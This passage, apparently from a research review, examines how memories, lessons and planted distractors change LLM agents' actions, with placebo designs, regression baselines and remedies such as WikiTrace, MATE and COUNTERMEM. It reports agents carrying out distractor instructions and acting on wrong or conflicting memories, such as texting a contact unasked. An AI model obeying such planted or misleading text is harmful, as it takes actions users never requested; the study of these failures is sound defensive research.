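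Mavali and colleagues define distraction resistance as the share of cases in which an agent sees the distractor and doesn't carry it out. To see what makes distractors hard to resist, they wrote three versions of each one. For a task about recovering lost changes to a personal website, they told the agent in every version to list the installed Python packages in a file. In the plainest version they cited a general policy on software packages, in the second they mentioned the web application, and in the third they claimed that the list would help restore the recent edits.

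MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distractors with unrelated wording, 68% of those that fitted the workspace and 50% of those that fitted the task. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. The requested action was equally useless in every version, so the difference must have come from the wording. Hard negatives have a similar effect on question answering, although here the agent acts on the misleading text instead of just giving a wrong answer.

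The useful cue also made the distractor more effective. When the researchers removed the cue and kept only the distractor, the two models carried out the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the distractor gains credibility from the useful information beside it. But removing the cue also takes away a detail the agent needs, so its behaviour may have changed for other reasons. If their explanation is right, a bad lesson could be more dangerous when a system retrieves it together with a good one. In MemTrapBench, by contrast, adding memories reduced the harm, but those additional memories were wrong too.

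Skill at terminal tasks didn't predict resistance. These are five of the ten agents, with their scores on the original tasks:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Distractors resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 52% |

Agents often finished the user's task and also carried out the distractor. The researchers had designed the distractors not to interfere with the main task, so following one didn't normally cause failure. Low resistance therefore shows a tendency to do unrequested work, while damage per compliance measures lost successes. An agent with low resistance could still complete nearly everything the user asked for, and a benchmark that checks only the final result would count that as a success.

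## Can memory change behaviour regardless of what the lesson says?

Adding a memory can change an agent's actions even when the memory has nothing to do with the task. On simulated websites, unrelated memories changed average success by only a few percentage points, while helpful ones raised it by as much as 31. But results on individual tasks can change by more than the average does. In tests of one memory system, strings of symbols worked about as well as real lessons. Comparing an agent with and without memory is therefore not enough to show that the agent used the lesson.

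### Why a different result doesn't prove that the agent used the lesson

The argument has four steps:

1. A language model computes each action from its whole input.
2. Irrelevant words can influence that computation (entrainment, for example, makes a model more likely to repeat them), and so can the length of the input and the position of the other text.
3. Adding a memory introduces new words, makes the input longer and moves some of the text around it.
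4. The agent's behaviour can therefore change even if the lesson's advice plays no part in its decision.

This argument shows only that an effect is possible, and the size of the effect depends on how close the agent is to choosing another action. Suppose an agent always takes the most probable action, and its model assigns a probability of 50.1% to opening the fridge and 49.9% to going to the sink. If a few irrelevant words shift 0.2 percentage points from the fridge to the sink, the agent goes to the sink, and the rest of the run may be different. If the model had assigned 90% to the fridge, the same shift would not have changed the agent's choice.

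### Splitting the effect in two

A placebo makes it possible to measure the two parts separately. If Y is the success rate in each condition, then

$$Y_{\text{lesson}} - Y_{\text{none}} = (Y_{\text{filler}} - Y_{\text{none}}) + (Y_{\text{lesson}} - Y_{\text{filler}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding an irrelevant memory to the input, and the second is the additional effect of replacing that memory with this particular lesson.

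Chen and colleagues ran all three conditions on MemTrapBench. As filler, they used a helpful memory for a different task, in the same format and of similar length. For example, if the task was to add a product review, the filler might explain how to update a shipping address.

Helpful memories raised Qwen3.5-9B's success by 25.5 points and unrelated ones lowered it by 2.6, so the content of the helpful memories was worth 25.5 − (−2.6) = 28.1 points. Out of 231 tasks, the agent solved 25 without memory, 19 with unrelated memories and 84 with helpful ones. The same calculation for all four models gives these differences, in percentage points:

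| Model | Unrelated minus none | Helpful minus unrelated | Conflicting minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −2.6 | +28.1 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.3 | +29.4 | −22.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +0.9 | +29.0 | −11.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −1.7 | +31.1 | −24.3 |

The content of the memory accounts for nearly all of the change in success, but the benchmark's design makes the benefit of helpful memories unusually large. In about a quarter of the tasks, the helpful memory contains a value that the agent needs. The published percentages imply that these tasks account for 38 of the 59 additional tasks Qwen3.5-9B solved. On the other 174 tasks, helpful memories raised its success by about 12 points.

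Unrelated memories had a slightly larger effect on the WebArena tasks, changing success by +1.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, −2.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and +4.5 for Gemma-4-26B, although the paper elsewhere describes the effect as within 3 points. For Gemma, the measured harm from conflicting memories therefore depends on the comparison. They lowered its success by 4.5 points compared with no memory, but by 9.0 compared with unrelated memories. The difference is only a few tasks, so it could easily be chance.

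### What a placebo leaves out

The size of each part depends on the filler. An unrelated memory about the same website might still help the agent by naming a useful menu, or mislead it by naming the wrong one. A row of symbols would avoid this problem, but it looks nothing like a lesson, so it might affect the model differently.

The second part also combines the effect of the advice with the effect of its wording. A helpful memory for the review task contains the button name "Write a Review", while the address memory doesn't. An agent could click that button because it understood the advice, or because the name's appearance in the input made the agent more likely to generate it.

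In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using a fixed set of search results. When the agent's memory included a note that the user preferred a particular news publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. The questions and search results were the same with and without the note, so the note must have caused the change.

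The models may have tried to satisfy the user's preference, but the note about a preferred publisher also put the publisher's name in the input, which could have made the models more likely to repeat it. A better placebo would mention the same publisher without expressing a preference, for example in a note that the user once walked past its office.

Hagar also found that memories identifying the user as a Republican shifted citations towards right-leaning sources. Repetition is a less likely explanation for this result, because such a memory doesn't need to name any publisher.

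### Gains and losses that cancel out

Qwen3.5-9B solved six fewer tasks on MemTrapBench when given unrelated memories. This is a net change, so it could mean six new failures, or 16 new failures and ten new successes.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, use two measures to distinguish these cases. If changing the memory turns b successes into failures and c failures into successes in n paired runs, then

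$$D = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \rho = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

Across 231 tasks, there were 16 losses and 10 gains, so the net loss (D) is 2.6% and the share of outcomes that changed (ρ) is 11.3%.

They applied these measures to simulated robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The memories were lists of numbers that the models had learned to write and read. In a task called Remember Color, the researchers changed stored numbers by the smallest amount the number format allows. This should not have changed the memory's meaning, but 11.9% of 388 paired outcomes changed. No outcomes changed when they repeated the runs with an exact copy of the memory.

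The researchers also replaced stored records with others that contained either the same key fact or a different one. Changing the fact had no clear effect on the outcomes beyond that of replacing the record. If they had tested only replacements with a different fact, they might have taken the changed outcomes as evidence that the robot was using the fact.

This result calls for caution for three reasons. Both the tiny change and the replacements used a software routine that the exact copies bypassed, so the routine may have changed some outcomes. The robot succeeded about as often as expected from guessing, which makes it hard to detect any use of the fact. And in 17% to 30% of the runs, the replacement record didn't reach every decision it should have.

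The result was less extreme in a second task, Shell Game, where the robot has to touch the correct cup. In this version, the camera goes dark early on. The tiny numerical change altered 1.0% or 2.5% of outcomes, depending on the memory design. Shuffling the retrieved values altered 6.0% to 6.8%, and replacing them with random values altered 7.0% to 7.3%. Larger disturbances changed more outcomes, but the small difference between shuffling and replacing could be due to chance.

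Reading from memory raised success slightly in this version, from 69.5% to 73.5%. But the robot can touch a wrong cup first and still succeed, so success doesn't require remembering the right one. In a separate test with the camera on, the robot visited the correct cup first in 88 of 177 successful runs with memory and 88 of 178 without.

Luo and colleagues then built a task that the robot couldn't solve reliably without remembering. The robot sees which of two drawers an object belongs in, goes through other episodes, and must later choose between the drawers when both are closed and look the same. With memory, the system always chose correctly, and task success rose from 39.1% to 74.3%. The remaining failures came from the robot's movements. In a separate test of the part that chooses the drawer, changing the key fact altered its decisions, while tiny numerical changes and replacements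 with the same fact did not. The method can therefore detect when a system uses a stored fact, although the part tested was a scripted program, not a learned model.

These experiments show that a memory can influence outcomes even when there is no evidence that the system is using the fact stored in it. They don't measure how often a small change to a written lesson would alter a language agent's actions.

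### How much changes without any memory?

Unlike the robot runs, language agents' runs usually aren't exactly repeatable, so chance contributes to both their Gain and their Regression. Gain is the success rate with memory on tasks the agent usually fails without it, and Regression is the failure rate with memory on tasks the agent usually solves without it.

Regression and Gain can both be high even if the memory does nothing. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, with or without memory. A researcher runs each task three times without memory and records the majority outcome. On average, this labels 896 tasks as solved and 104 as failed. In one more run, the agent will fail about 179 of the "solved" tasks and solve about 83 of the "failed" ones, so Regression is 20% and Gain is 80%.

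To measure this chance component, Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory. Its Regression averaged 9.7% across eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and phone apps. A memory system with the same Regression would therefore be no more disruptive, on balance, than running the agent again.

Lee and colleagues tested three established systems, ExpeL, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, and their Regression was about the same as in these reruns or higher. Regression was 4.5% with WikiTrace, the system Lee and colleagues built, and 6.5% when the agent got the same lessons without access to the runs they came from. Both figures are below the rerun baseline, so both kinds of memory seem to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve, although only WikiTrace's confidence interval was entirely below the baseline's.

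Gain should also be measured against the rerun baseline. The established systems exceeded that baseline by 7 to 14 points, the lessons alone by 27, and WikiTrace by 35.

### Which failures come from a lesson?

Lee and colleagues also looked for the causes of individual failures. They collected 355 runs in which the agent failed with memory on a task it had solved in all three of its original runs without memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared each failed run with a successful run and identified where they first diverged in a way that led to the failure. It then assigned the failure to one of five categories:

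| Memory system | Wrong item | Valid item, outside its scope | Valid item, misused | Better item available | No link to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 31 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 52 |
| ReasoningBank | 15 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 41 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 2 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 36 |
| Lessons only | 15 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| WikiTrace | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| All | 70 | 41 | 45 | 28 | 171 |

Nearly half of the failures, 171, had no visible link to any memory item. Wrong memory items caused 70. Only 41, or 12%, came from applying a valid lesson outside its scope, the mismatch that similarity search is most likely to cause.

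One out-of-scope failure occurred in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated phone apps. The user asked the agent to do what a contact called Ronald had requested in his last message. Ronald wanted an Amazon order and a payment request, but no reply. ReasoningBank had stored a lesson that advised replying with the answer when a contact asks for information by text. The agent cited this lesson and texted Ronald a confirmation. The task failed because the text added phone records that the task didn't require.

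Wrong items caused 31 failures in ExpeL and 2 in Agent Workflow Memory, while items used outside their scope caused 5 and 11. The systems may differ because ExpeL stores general rules, which can be false, while Agent Workflow Memory stores steps that worked at least once but may not suit the new task.

The GPT-5.6 judge linked a failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning mentioned or closely paraphrased an item, or if its actions followed an item's steps and departed from what the agent did without memory. This rule would miss any influence that came only from a memory's length or irrelevant words, because such influence would meet neither condition. The 171 unlinked failures are therefore a mixture of chance, ordinary mistakes and perhaps some effects of the memory's presence.

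The rule could also find links that aren't real. An agent might cite a lesson to justify something it would have done anyway, or take the steps it describes by coincidence. One could estimate these false positives by showing the judge failed runs without memory, paired with memories the agent never saw, and counting how often it reports a link.

Lessons may have caused roughly half of these failures, yet the established systems' Regression was not much higher than the rerun baseline. This is probably because memory also prevented some failures that would otherwise have happened by chance.

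### When symbols work as well as lessons

On MemTrapBench, almost all of the benefit came from the content of the memory. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found nearly the opposite with ReasoningBank's lessons. They tested four memory systems by damaging the stored text in different ways:

- Empty: the heading that introduces the memory stays, but nothing follows it.
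- Shuffled: the steps of a past trajectory appear in random order.
- Corrupted: a lesson has some of its key parts altered, such as the actions it names.
- Irrelevant: an unrelated trajectory or lesson replaces the original.
- Filler: meaningless characters such as "%$#&" replace the lesson.

Some systems stored both whole trajectories and lessons. In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the trajectories lowered success on most tasks, and replacing them with irrelevant ones lowered it by a similar amount. The benefit therefore came mostly from the content of the trajectories, as we would expect if agents copy their records. Damaging or removing the lessons usually made little difference.

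ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so trajectories couldn't overshadow them. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant text or symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. Most of the benefit was therefore the difference between filler and no memory, the first part of the split above.

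Zhao and colleagues suggest that a row of symbols helps because the agent responds to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. Another possible reason is ReasoningBank's original instruction to consider each lesson at every step. If that instruction remains when symbols replace the lessons, it could make the agent think more carefully about its next action. Removing only the memory or only the instruction would test this directly.

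The difference from MemTrapBench is probably due largely to the lessons. MemTrapBench's helpful memories describe the correct route through the exact task, while ReasoningBank's lessons come from other tasks and are often general. A reminder to check a page carefully may add little to what the model already does, so replacing it with symbols does little harm.

An unchanged success rate also doesn't prove that the agent ignored its lessons. They might have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and replacing them would then remove both effects. Zhao and colleagues' own analysis supports this. They examined tasks that agents solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. On the shopping tasks, they attributed 45% of these failures for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 79% for Qwen3-32B to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal. If that is right, the lessons affected what the agents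 did, though some of these failures may have been due to chance.

To look for a cause inside the model, Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the input influenced the output of Qwen models using ExpeL. For each attention head, they calculated

$$\text{IG} = A^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right|$$

Here A contains the head's attention weights, and the derivative measures how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to each weight. Multiplying them entry by entry gives a high score to text that receives attention and also affects the output. Lessons had low scores throughout the model, whether intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Past trajectories had moderate scores, and the record of the current task had the highest scores in the later layers. The low scores are consistent with the model making little use of its lessons, but they don't show whether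 it is wrongly neglecting good advice or is right to give vague advice little weight.

Memory also matters less when a model can do the task without it. With Qwen3-32B and ExpeL, replacing the lessons with symbols changed the score from 62 to 64 on one set of 100 questions and from 48 to 45 on another. Replacing the trajectories with irrelevant ones gave scores of 63 and 47. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in knowledge was enough to answer many of these questions.

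### Facts that agents retrieve but don't use

It's easier to tell whether an agent used a memory when the memory contains a specific value the agent can't get anywhere else. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) designed such tasks for agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, an agent and a customer agree on the amount of a refund in one session. In a later session, the agent has to pay it, but the amount appears only in memory.

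An automatic check confirmed that the values needed for the new task weren't in its input or the starting database. Agents without memory solved none of these tasks. Irrelevant text couldn't supply the missing values either, so a placebo matters less here than in a test where the agent can succeed without memory.

The hardest tasks included an update, such as a revised refund amount, and the agent had to use the latest value. With GPT-4.1-mini and a memory that retrieved records by similarity, the correct value was in the retrieved text in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. It didn't use the correct value in the other 25, a share of 0.45 that Mishra and Mishra call the Ignore Rate. An earlier version that searched by keyword had an Ignore Rate of 0.53.

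The name is a little misleading, because the agent may not have ignored its memory in the other 25 cases. The system often retrieved the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was more recent. An agent that paid the old amount would count as ignoring the new one, even though it had followed a record from memory. So some of these cases were probably conflicts between memories.

The measure also misses some real uses of memory, because it looks for the correct value in the agent's tool calls and an agent may write that value in a different format. A human reviewer agreed with the automatic result in 93 of 100 cases. In the other seven, the agent had used a value that the check missed, so the true Ignore Rate is probably somewhat lower than the measured one.

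Mishra and Mishra also added bad records to the customer-support agent's memory. Irrelevant records had small effects that could have been due to chance. Outdated records lowered success by 25 points in the worst case, which used a memory that combined stored facts and similarity search. As in MemTrapBench, plausible but wrong text did far more damage than irrelevant text.

### Extra searching

Irrelevant text can change how an agent works without changing its final decision. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that had to check certain facts before taking actions such as issuing a refund. The researchers made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent lacked enough evidence to act, and then gave it the relevant tool results with or without irrelevant records.

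The irrelevant records made agents request information an average of 1.0 to 1.2 more times per task in all three combinations of model and agent software. They did not detectably change how often the agents took the action, but with only 42 or 43 cases per combination, the test could have missed a moderate effect. In a related comparison, one agent acted in 14 of 43 cases instead of 20, and even that difference of 14 percentage points wasn't clearly distinguishable from zero.

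These records came from tools, not from the agent's memory of earlier tasks, but an irrelevant memory could plausibly have the same effect. A test that measures only success would miss the extra calls. These calls take time and cost money, and each result makes the agent's input longer.

### What would show that an agent used a lesson?

Suppose an agent has to cool some tin until it solidifies, and a stored lesson recommends the freezer. The agent succeeds with the lesson and fails without it. To find out whether it used the advice, a researcher would need several comparisons:

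| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs without memory | How often the outcome changes by chance |
| No memory and an unrelated lesson of the same length, format and position | The effect of having a memory in the input |
| The unrelated lesson and the freezer lesson | The combined effect of the advice and its wording |
| The freezer lesson and a paraphrase with the same advice | The effect of wording alone |
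| The freezer lesson and a copy that recommends the stove | The effect of changing the advice, along with one word |

The last two comparisons are most informative together. If changing "freezer" to "stove" alters many more runs than a paraphrase does, the agent is probably responding to the advice. Luo and colleagues measure this by taking the share of outcomes that change when the fact is different and subtracting the share that change when the same fact appears in a different record.

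The researcher should also record the agent's actions. If the agent goes to the stove when the lesson recommends it, that is stronger evidence that the advice affects behaviour than a lower success rate would be. Entrainment could still contribute, because the word "stove" is now in the input. A further test could use two lessons that mention both appliances but swap which one they recommend, so that the words stay the same and only the advice changes.

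The records should include the full input at each step, because a lesson that never reached the model can't have influenced it. Hagar's software saves these inputs, repeats each condition and can run the conditions in random order. Random order matters because a company may change its model during an experiment, and the change could otherwise look like an effect of memory.

Small effects also require many tasks. For paired runs, the approximate 95% margin of error on the average change is

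$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\rho - D^2}{n}}$$

If 10% of outcomes change and the gains and losses nearly cancel out, the margin of error with 231 tasks is about 4 points. The effects of unrelated memories on MemTrapBench were all smaller than that. Measuring such an effect to within 1 point would take about 3,800 tasks.

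## What reduces the harm, and what does it cost?

The remedies that worked best in tests either store when a lesson applies or let the agent check the lesson against the run it came from. Stricter similarity search didn't help, and a general warning to be careful also reduced the benefit of good memories. Most remedies take extra resources to prepare or run, and the published tests often leave out some of these.

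### Stricter retrieval

Chen and colleagues tried raising the relevance score that a memory needs before the system retrieves it. They tested this with the automatically generated memories that had mixed effects on the full set of WebArena tasks. The stricter threshold moved the effect of memory from −1.9 to −2.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and from +1.7 to −1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. Differences this small could be chance, but they give no sign that the threshold helped.

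The tin example shows why a cut-off might not help. One set at 0.8 would remove the useful procedure for freezing water, which scored 0.73, and keep the melting procedure, which scored 0.89.

Changing the format of the memories didn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues compared four formats, from loose reflections to lists of dos and don'ts, and reported that more structure strengthened both the helpful and the harmful effects.

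Other remedies change what the system can find. As described earlier, deleting records that led to poor results helped when the evaluator was reliable, and contrast edges helped on heating and cooling tasks.

### Storing conditions with the lesson

Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, argues that a past experience can be relevant to a question and still be the wrong one to apply. The system in that paper answers questions about long stored texts, such as months of conversation. It first finds an answer without using past experience. It then considers operations that worked before, such as shortening an answer or choosing the latest event, and lets one change the answer only if it passes four checks:

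- Type of text: the operation suits the stored material. A rule for tracking dates in a conversation may not suit a novel.
- Type of answer: the result still answers the question. A shorter answer is often better for "where" but may lose the explanation that "why" requires.
- Evidence: the retrieved text supports the change. The system vetoes a change that would reduce a full date to a year, or replace an exact count with "at least three".
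- Past usefulness: operations of this type have improved answers in other conversations.

If no operation passes, the first answer stands. The usefulness of an operation e is

$$\Delta(e) = R(\text{answer with } e) - R(\text{answer without } e)$$

where R is the answer's score. The system can't calculate this for a new question, because scoring needs the right answer, so it relies on the effects it recorded for other conversations.

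CAVE-Mem scored 60.4 with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a test with long conversations. The score measures word overlap with the right answer. A search agent that reuses past lessons without CAVE-Mem's checks scored 53.9, and one without past lessons scored 54.5.

These scores don't isolate the value of rejecting bad experience. The largest early improvement came from making answers fit the type of question, which could help even an agent that had never received a misleading lesson. The system also changed few answers on other datasets. On questions about long stories, it changed 16 of 300 and raised the score from 38.7 to 39.4. On the shortest version of HotpotQA, it changed none of the 128 answers, so its 2.2-point lead over the best competitor must have come from something else.

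Li doesn't report how many tokens or how much time the method uses, but someone has to write the operations and vetoes. An agent that takes actions would also need an equivalent of the first answer, such as the action it would choose without memory.

### Translating old commands

Sometimes a record describes the right steps in commands that no longer work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, studied this in ALFWorld, using past trajectories written in an older command format. Their method, MATE, adapts each retrieved record with fixed rules:

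1. It removes the old instructions to the agent.
2. It pairs each action with what the agent observed before and after it.
3. It rewrites old commands that appear in a translation table, and leaves all others unchanged.
4. It arranges the result for the type of task and trims it to a token limit.

The table gives success rates on 134 tasks for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Memory | Average tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
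|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records, old commands | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full records, commands rewritten | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| List of actions only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

Rewriting the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines but raised the smaller model's success by 62 points. The length of the old records explains much less of the harm. Cutting them to about 2,000 tokens without rewriting the commands raised success to only 23.1% for the smaller model and 80.6% for the larger one.

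With MATE, the smaller model solved 12 more tasks than it did without memory, and the larger model solved 8 more. Only the larger model's gain was statistically significant. MATE needs no extra calls to a language model and uses about a tenth as many tokens as the full records.

MATE does less well when the old commands still work. With new ALFWorld records in the current format, the smaller model solved 79.9% of tasks with full records and 76.9% with MATE. On a travel-planning test, the larger model passed 11.3% of tasks with full records and 6.4% with MATE, probably because planning depends on details that the shorter version omits. MATE also wouldn't screen out the melting procedure in the tin example, because the procedure's commands are valid and only its goal is wrong.

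### Testing corrections before storing them

A lesson drawn from a failure usually includes a guess about what would have worked. The system in Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, tests that guess before storing it. When an action fails, a model or a set of rules proposes up to four small edits to it. The system tries each edit from a copy of the state in which the action failed, and calculates the improvement:

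$$\Delta(a') = U(H(s, a')) - U(H(s, a))$$

Here a is the original action, a' is the edited action, and s is the state both start from. H is a program that tests the action, such as a software test suite, and U turns the result into a score from 0 to 1. The system can store an edit only if it raises the score by more than 0.05.

Suppose an agent has to find everyone aged at least 18 in a database but writes the filter "age > 18", which excludes people who are exactly 18. The system tries "age >= 18", confirms that the result is better, and stores the correction with the condition that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value. The correction would be wrong for a later request for people strictly older than 18.

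On a new task, the system filters stored corrections by their conditions and retrieves up to three. A small network then chooses one or none. Pu and colleagues trained it with rewards for solving tasks and penalties for failed attempts, tests and tokens.

In tests on look-alike tasks, where an old correction seems to fit but is wrong, using memory worsened the outcome in 27.6% of cases with ReasoningBank and 11.8% with COUNTERMEM. Removing the stored conditions raised COUNTERMEM's rate to 34.2%, higher than ReasoningBank's. Testing a correction on the original task therefore wasn't enough to make it safe on another.

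COUNTERMEM still retrieved something on 91.5% of look-alike tasks, so the conditions don't seem to work by leaving the agent without memory. They may have led it to retrieve better records or helped it adapt the ones it received.

Another experiment shuffled valid corrections so that they were attached to the wrong decisions. With gpt-oss-120b and a standard agent loop called ReAct, matched corrections raised the average score by 18.5 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 1.1. Matched corrections changed the agent's action more often than shuffled ones (0.29 versus 0.21 changes per retrieved record), but caused fewer harmful changes (0.03 versus 0.17 per record). A system that only reduced memory's influence would not distinguish matched corrections from shuffled ones.

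Storing untested suggestions raised the average score by only 5.2 points, and testing alternatives during a task without storing them raised it by 7.1, so testing and storing both seem to contribute. But some comparison scores are odd, so small differences between methods may not mean much. For example, generating several candidate answers per task lowered the ReAct agent's coding score from 48.7 to 38.1.

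Agents with COUNTERMEM used 7.7% to 42.0% fewer tokens during tasks than the same agents without added memory. These figures don't include training the network that selects corrections. The method also needs a state that it can copy or reset and a program that can test the result. Databases and software repositories often provide both, but an agent can't reset a conversation with a real customer to try four other replies.

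### Letting the agent check the source

Lee and colleagues designed WikiTrace to keep the evidence for each lesson and leave the checking to the agent. It stores every past run in three linked layers: the full trajectory, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three short lessons. Each lesson records when it applies and whether its source run succeeded. WikiTrace never rewrites or deletes a lesson, which avoids the damage from repeated updates but leaves contradictions in the store.

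The agent starts with all the lessons and a list of the three past runs most similar to its task. Its prompt instructs it to open a source run after any failed action, or if a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failure or contradicts another lesson. The runs are read-only files that the agent can search.

In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent that could read the past runs opened the successful one, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no access to the runs followed the wrong lesson and failed.

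Across eight sets of tasks, the average scores and Regression rates were:

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (repeated runs) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

WikiTrace had the highest score on every set. Its lessons added 7.5 points over no memory, and access to the sources added another 3.2. The two sets of crafting tasks account for slightly more than half of both the total gain and the gain from source access.

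Lee and colleagues attribute the second gain to the source runs, but the lessons-only agent also lacked the instruction to check its lessons. That instruction may have made the WikiTrace agent more selective even when it opened no source runs. On the three text-based benchmarks, in runs where it didn't open a source, the WikiTrace agent still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the lessons-only agent and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Giving both agents the same instruction to question their lessons would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the source runs.

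Some evidence suggests that the sources themselves helped. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points when the agent opened a run because of a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubtful lesson, and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. But the agent chose when to look, so these cases may differ in other ways.

Access to sources also made lessons drawn only from failed runs less harmful. On the crafting tasks, Regression was 9.3% when the lessons came without their sources and 7.1% with them. The difference was smaller on ScienceWorld, where Regression was 9.4% without sources and 8.9% with them.

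WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone. That ratio may not hold for a large memory, because every lesson goes into the prompt. The tests drew on only 38 to 54 past runs per benchmark, or at most 162 lessons at three per run. With thousands of lessons, the system would have to select some of them, and it could again select the wrong ones.

### Warning the agent

A warning is much cheaper than a new memory system. Chen and colleagues added the instruction "verify before acting" to each memory and tested Qwen3.5-27B on MemTrapBench. The warning reduced the damage from conflicting memories by 17.2 points but also reduced the gain from helpful ones by 11.0:

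| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of conflicting memory | −21.2 | −4.0 |
| Effect of helpful memory | +30.7 | +19.7 |

The warning reduced the damage from memories by 81% and the benefit by 36%, so it seems to have made the agent somewhat more selective. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that it makes the agent "uniformly less compliant", but if the agent had used every memory less, the damage and the benefit should have fallen by similar proportions. Part of the difference between the two reductions could come from the benchmark, since the conflicting memories had already pushed success close to zero.

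Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how many memories are wrong. Suppose every memory either helps or conflicts, and a share p of them conflict. The warning then changes average success by

$$17.2p - 11.0(1-p) = 28.2p - 11.0$$

percentage points. This is positive only if p is greater than 11.0/28.2, or about 39%. The table shows the effect of using memory, compared with having none, for different shares of conflicting memories:

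| Share that conflict | Memory without warning | Memory with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +25.5 | +17.3 |
| 39% | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| 60% | −0.4 | +5.5 |
| 80% | −10.8 | +0.7 |

If one memory in ten is wrong, the warning lowers the score by about 8 points. If six in ten are wrong, the warning turns the set of memories from slightly harmful to useful.

Better selection can therefore make a warning unnecessary. When half of an agent's memories conflict, the warning raises its score by about 3 points. If a better filter reduces that share to a quarter, the same warning lowers the score by about 4 points.

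The 39% threshold comes from one model and one benchmark, where helpful memories describe the exact route and conflicting ones are traps. Real memories usually help less and mislead less, and many are irrelevant. If irrelevant memories have no effect with or without the warning, the warning helps overall when there are more than about 64 conflicting memories for every 100 helpful ones.

### Using memory only after a failure

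Another option is to attempt the task without memory and use memory only if that attempt fails. Chen and colleagues tested this with helpful memories:

| Policy | WebArena, Qwen3.5-27B | MemTrapBench, Qwen3.5-27B | MemTrapBench, Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.3% | 22.5% | 12.1% |
| Memory at every step | 41.6% | 53.2% | 42.0% |
| Memory only after failure | 50.6% | 53.7% | 43.2% |

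A second attempt without memory raised success by only 2 to 3 points, so the extra try explains little of the gain. On WebArena, the policy also scored 9 points higher than using memory from the start. Always supplying memory there seems to have broken nearly as many tasks as it fixed, and a first attempt without memory protects the tasks the agent can already solve.

Chen and colleagues didn't test the policy with conflicting memories, but it should limit the harm they do. If the system detects success perfectly and stops after a successful first attempt, a bad memory can't turn that success into a failure and can only waste a second attempt made after the first has failed.

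The benchmarks report whether each attempt succeeded, but a deployed agent often lacks this information. If the agent mistakes a failure for a success, it never consults a memory that could have helped. If it mistakes a success for a failure, it may repeat a finished task and follow a bad memory on the second attempt. The first attempt may also be impossible to undo, for example if the agent sent a refund to the wrong account.

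Weak agents need more attempts under the policy. Qwen3.5-27B fails 77.5% of MemTrapBench tasks without memory, so it needs about 1.8 attempts per task. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks would need 1.1.

### Training models to find the useful text

All the remedies so far leave the model unchanged. Lee, Jo and colleagues instead trained three models on NoisyInstruct, a set of questions that they combined with distractors, useful hints or both. They compared these approaches:

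- Prompting changes only the instructions.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers.
- Outcome reward uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones.
- RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward) adds a second reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. Another model compares this passage with the correct reference.

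With only an outcome reward, a model can earn credit by guessing or by recalling the answer from its earlier training. RARE also rewards it for finding the right source. These are the average scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives, again as harmonic means:

| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
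| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

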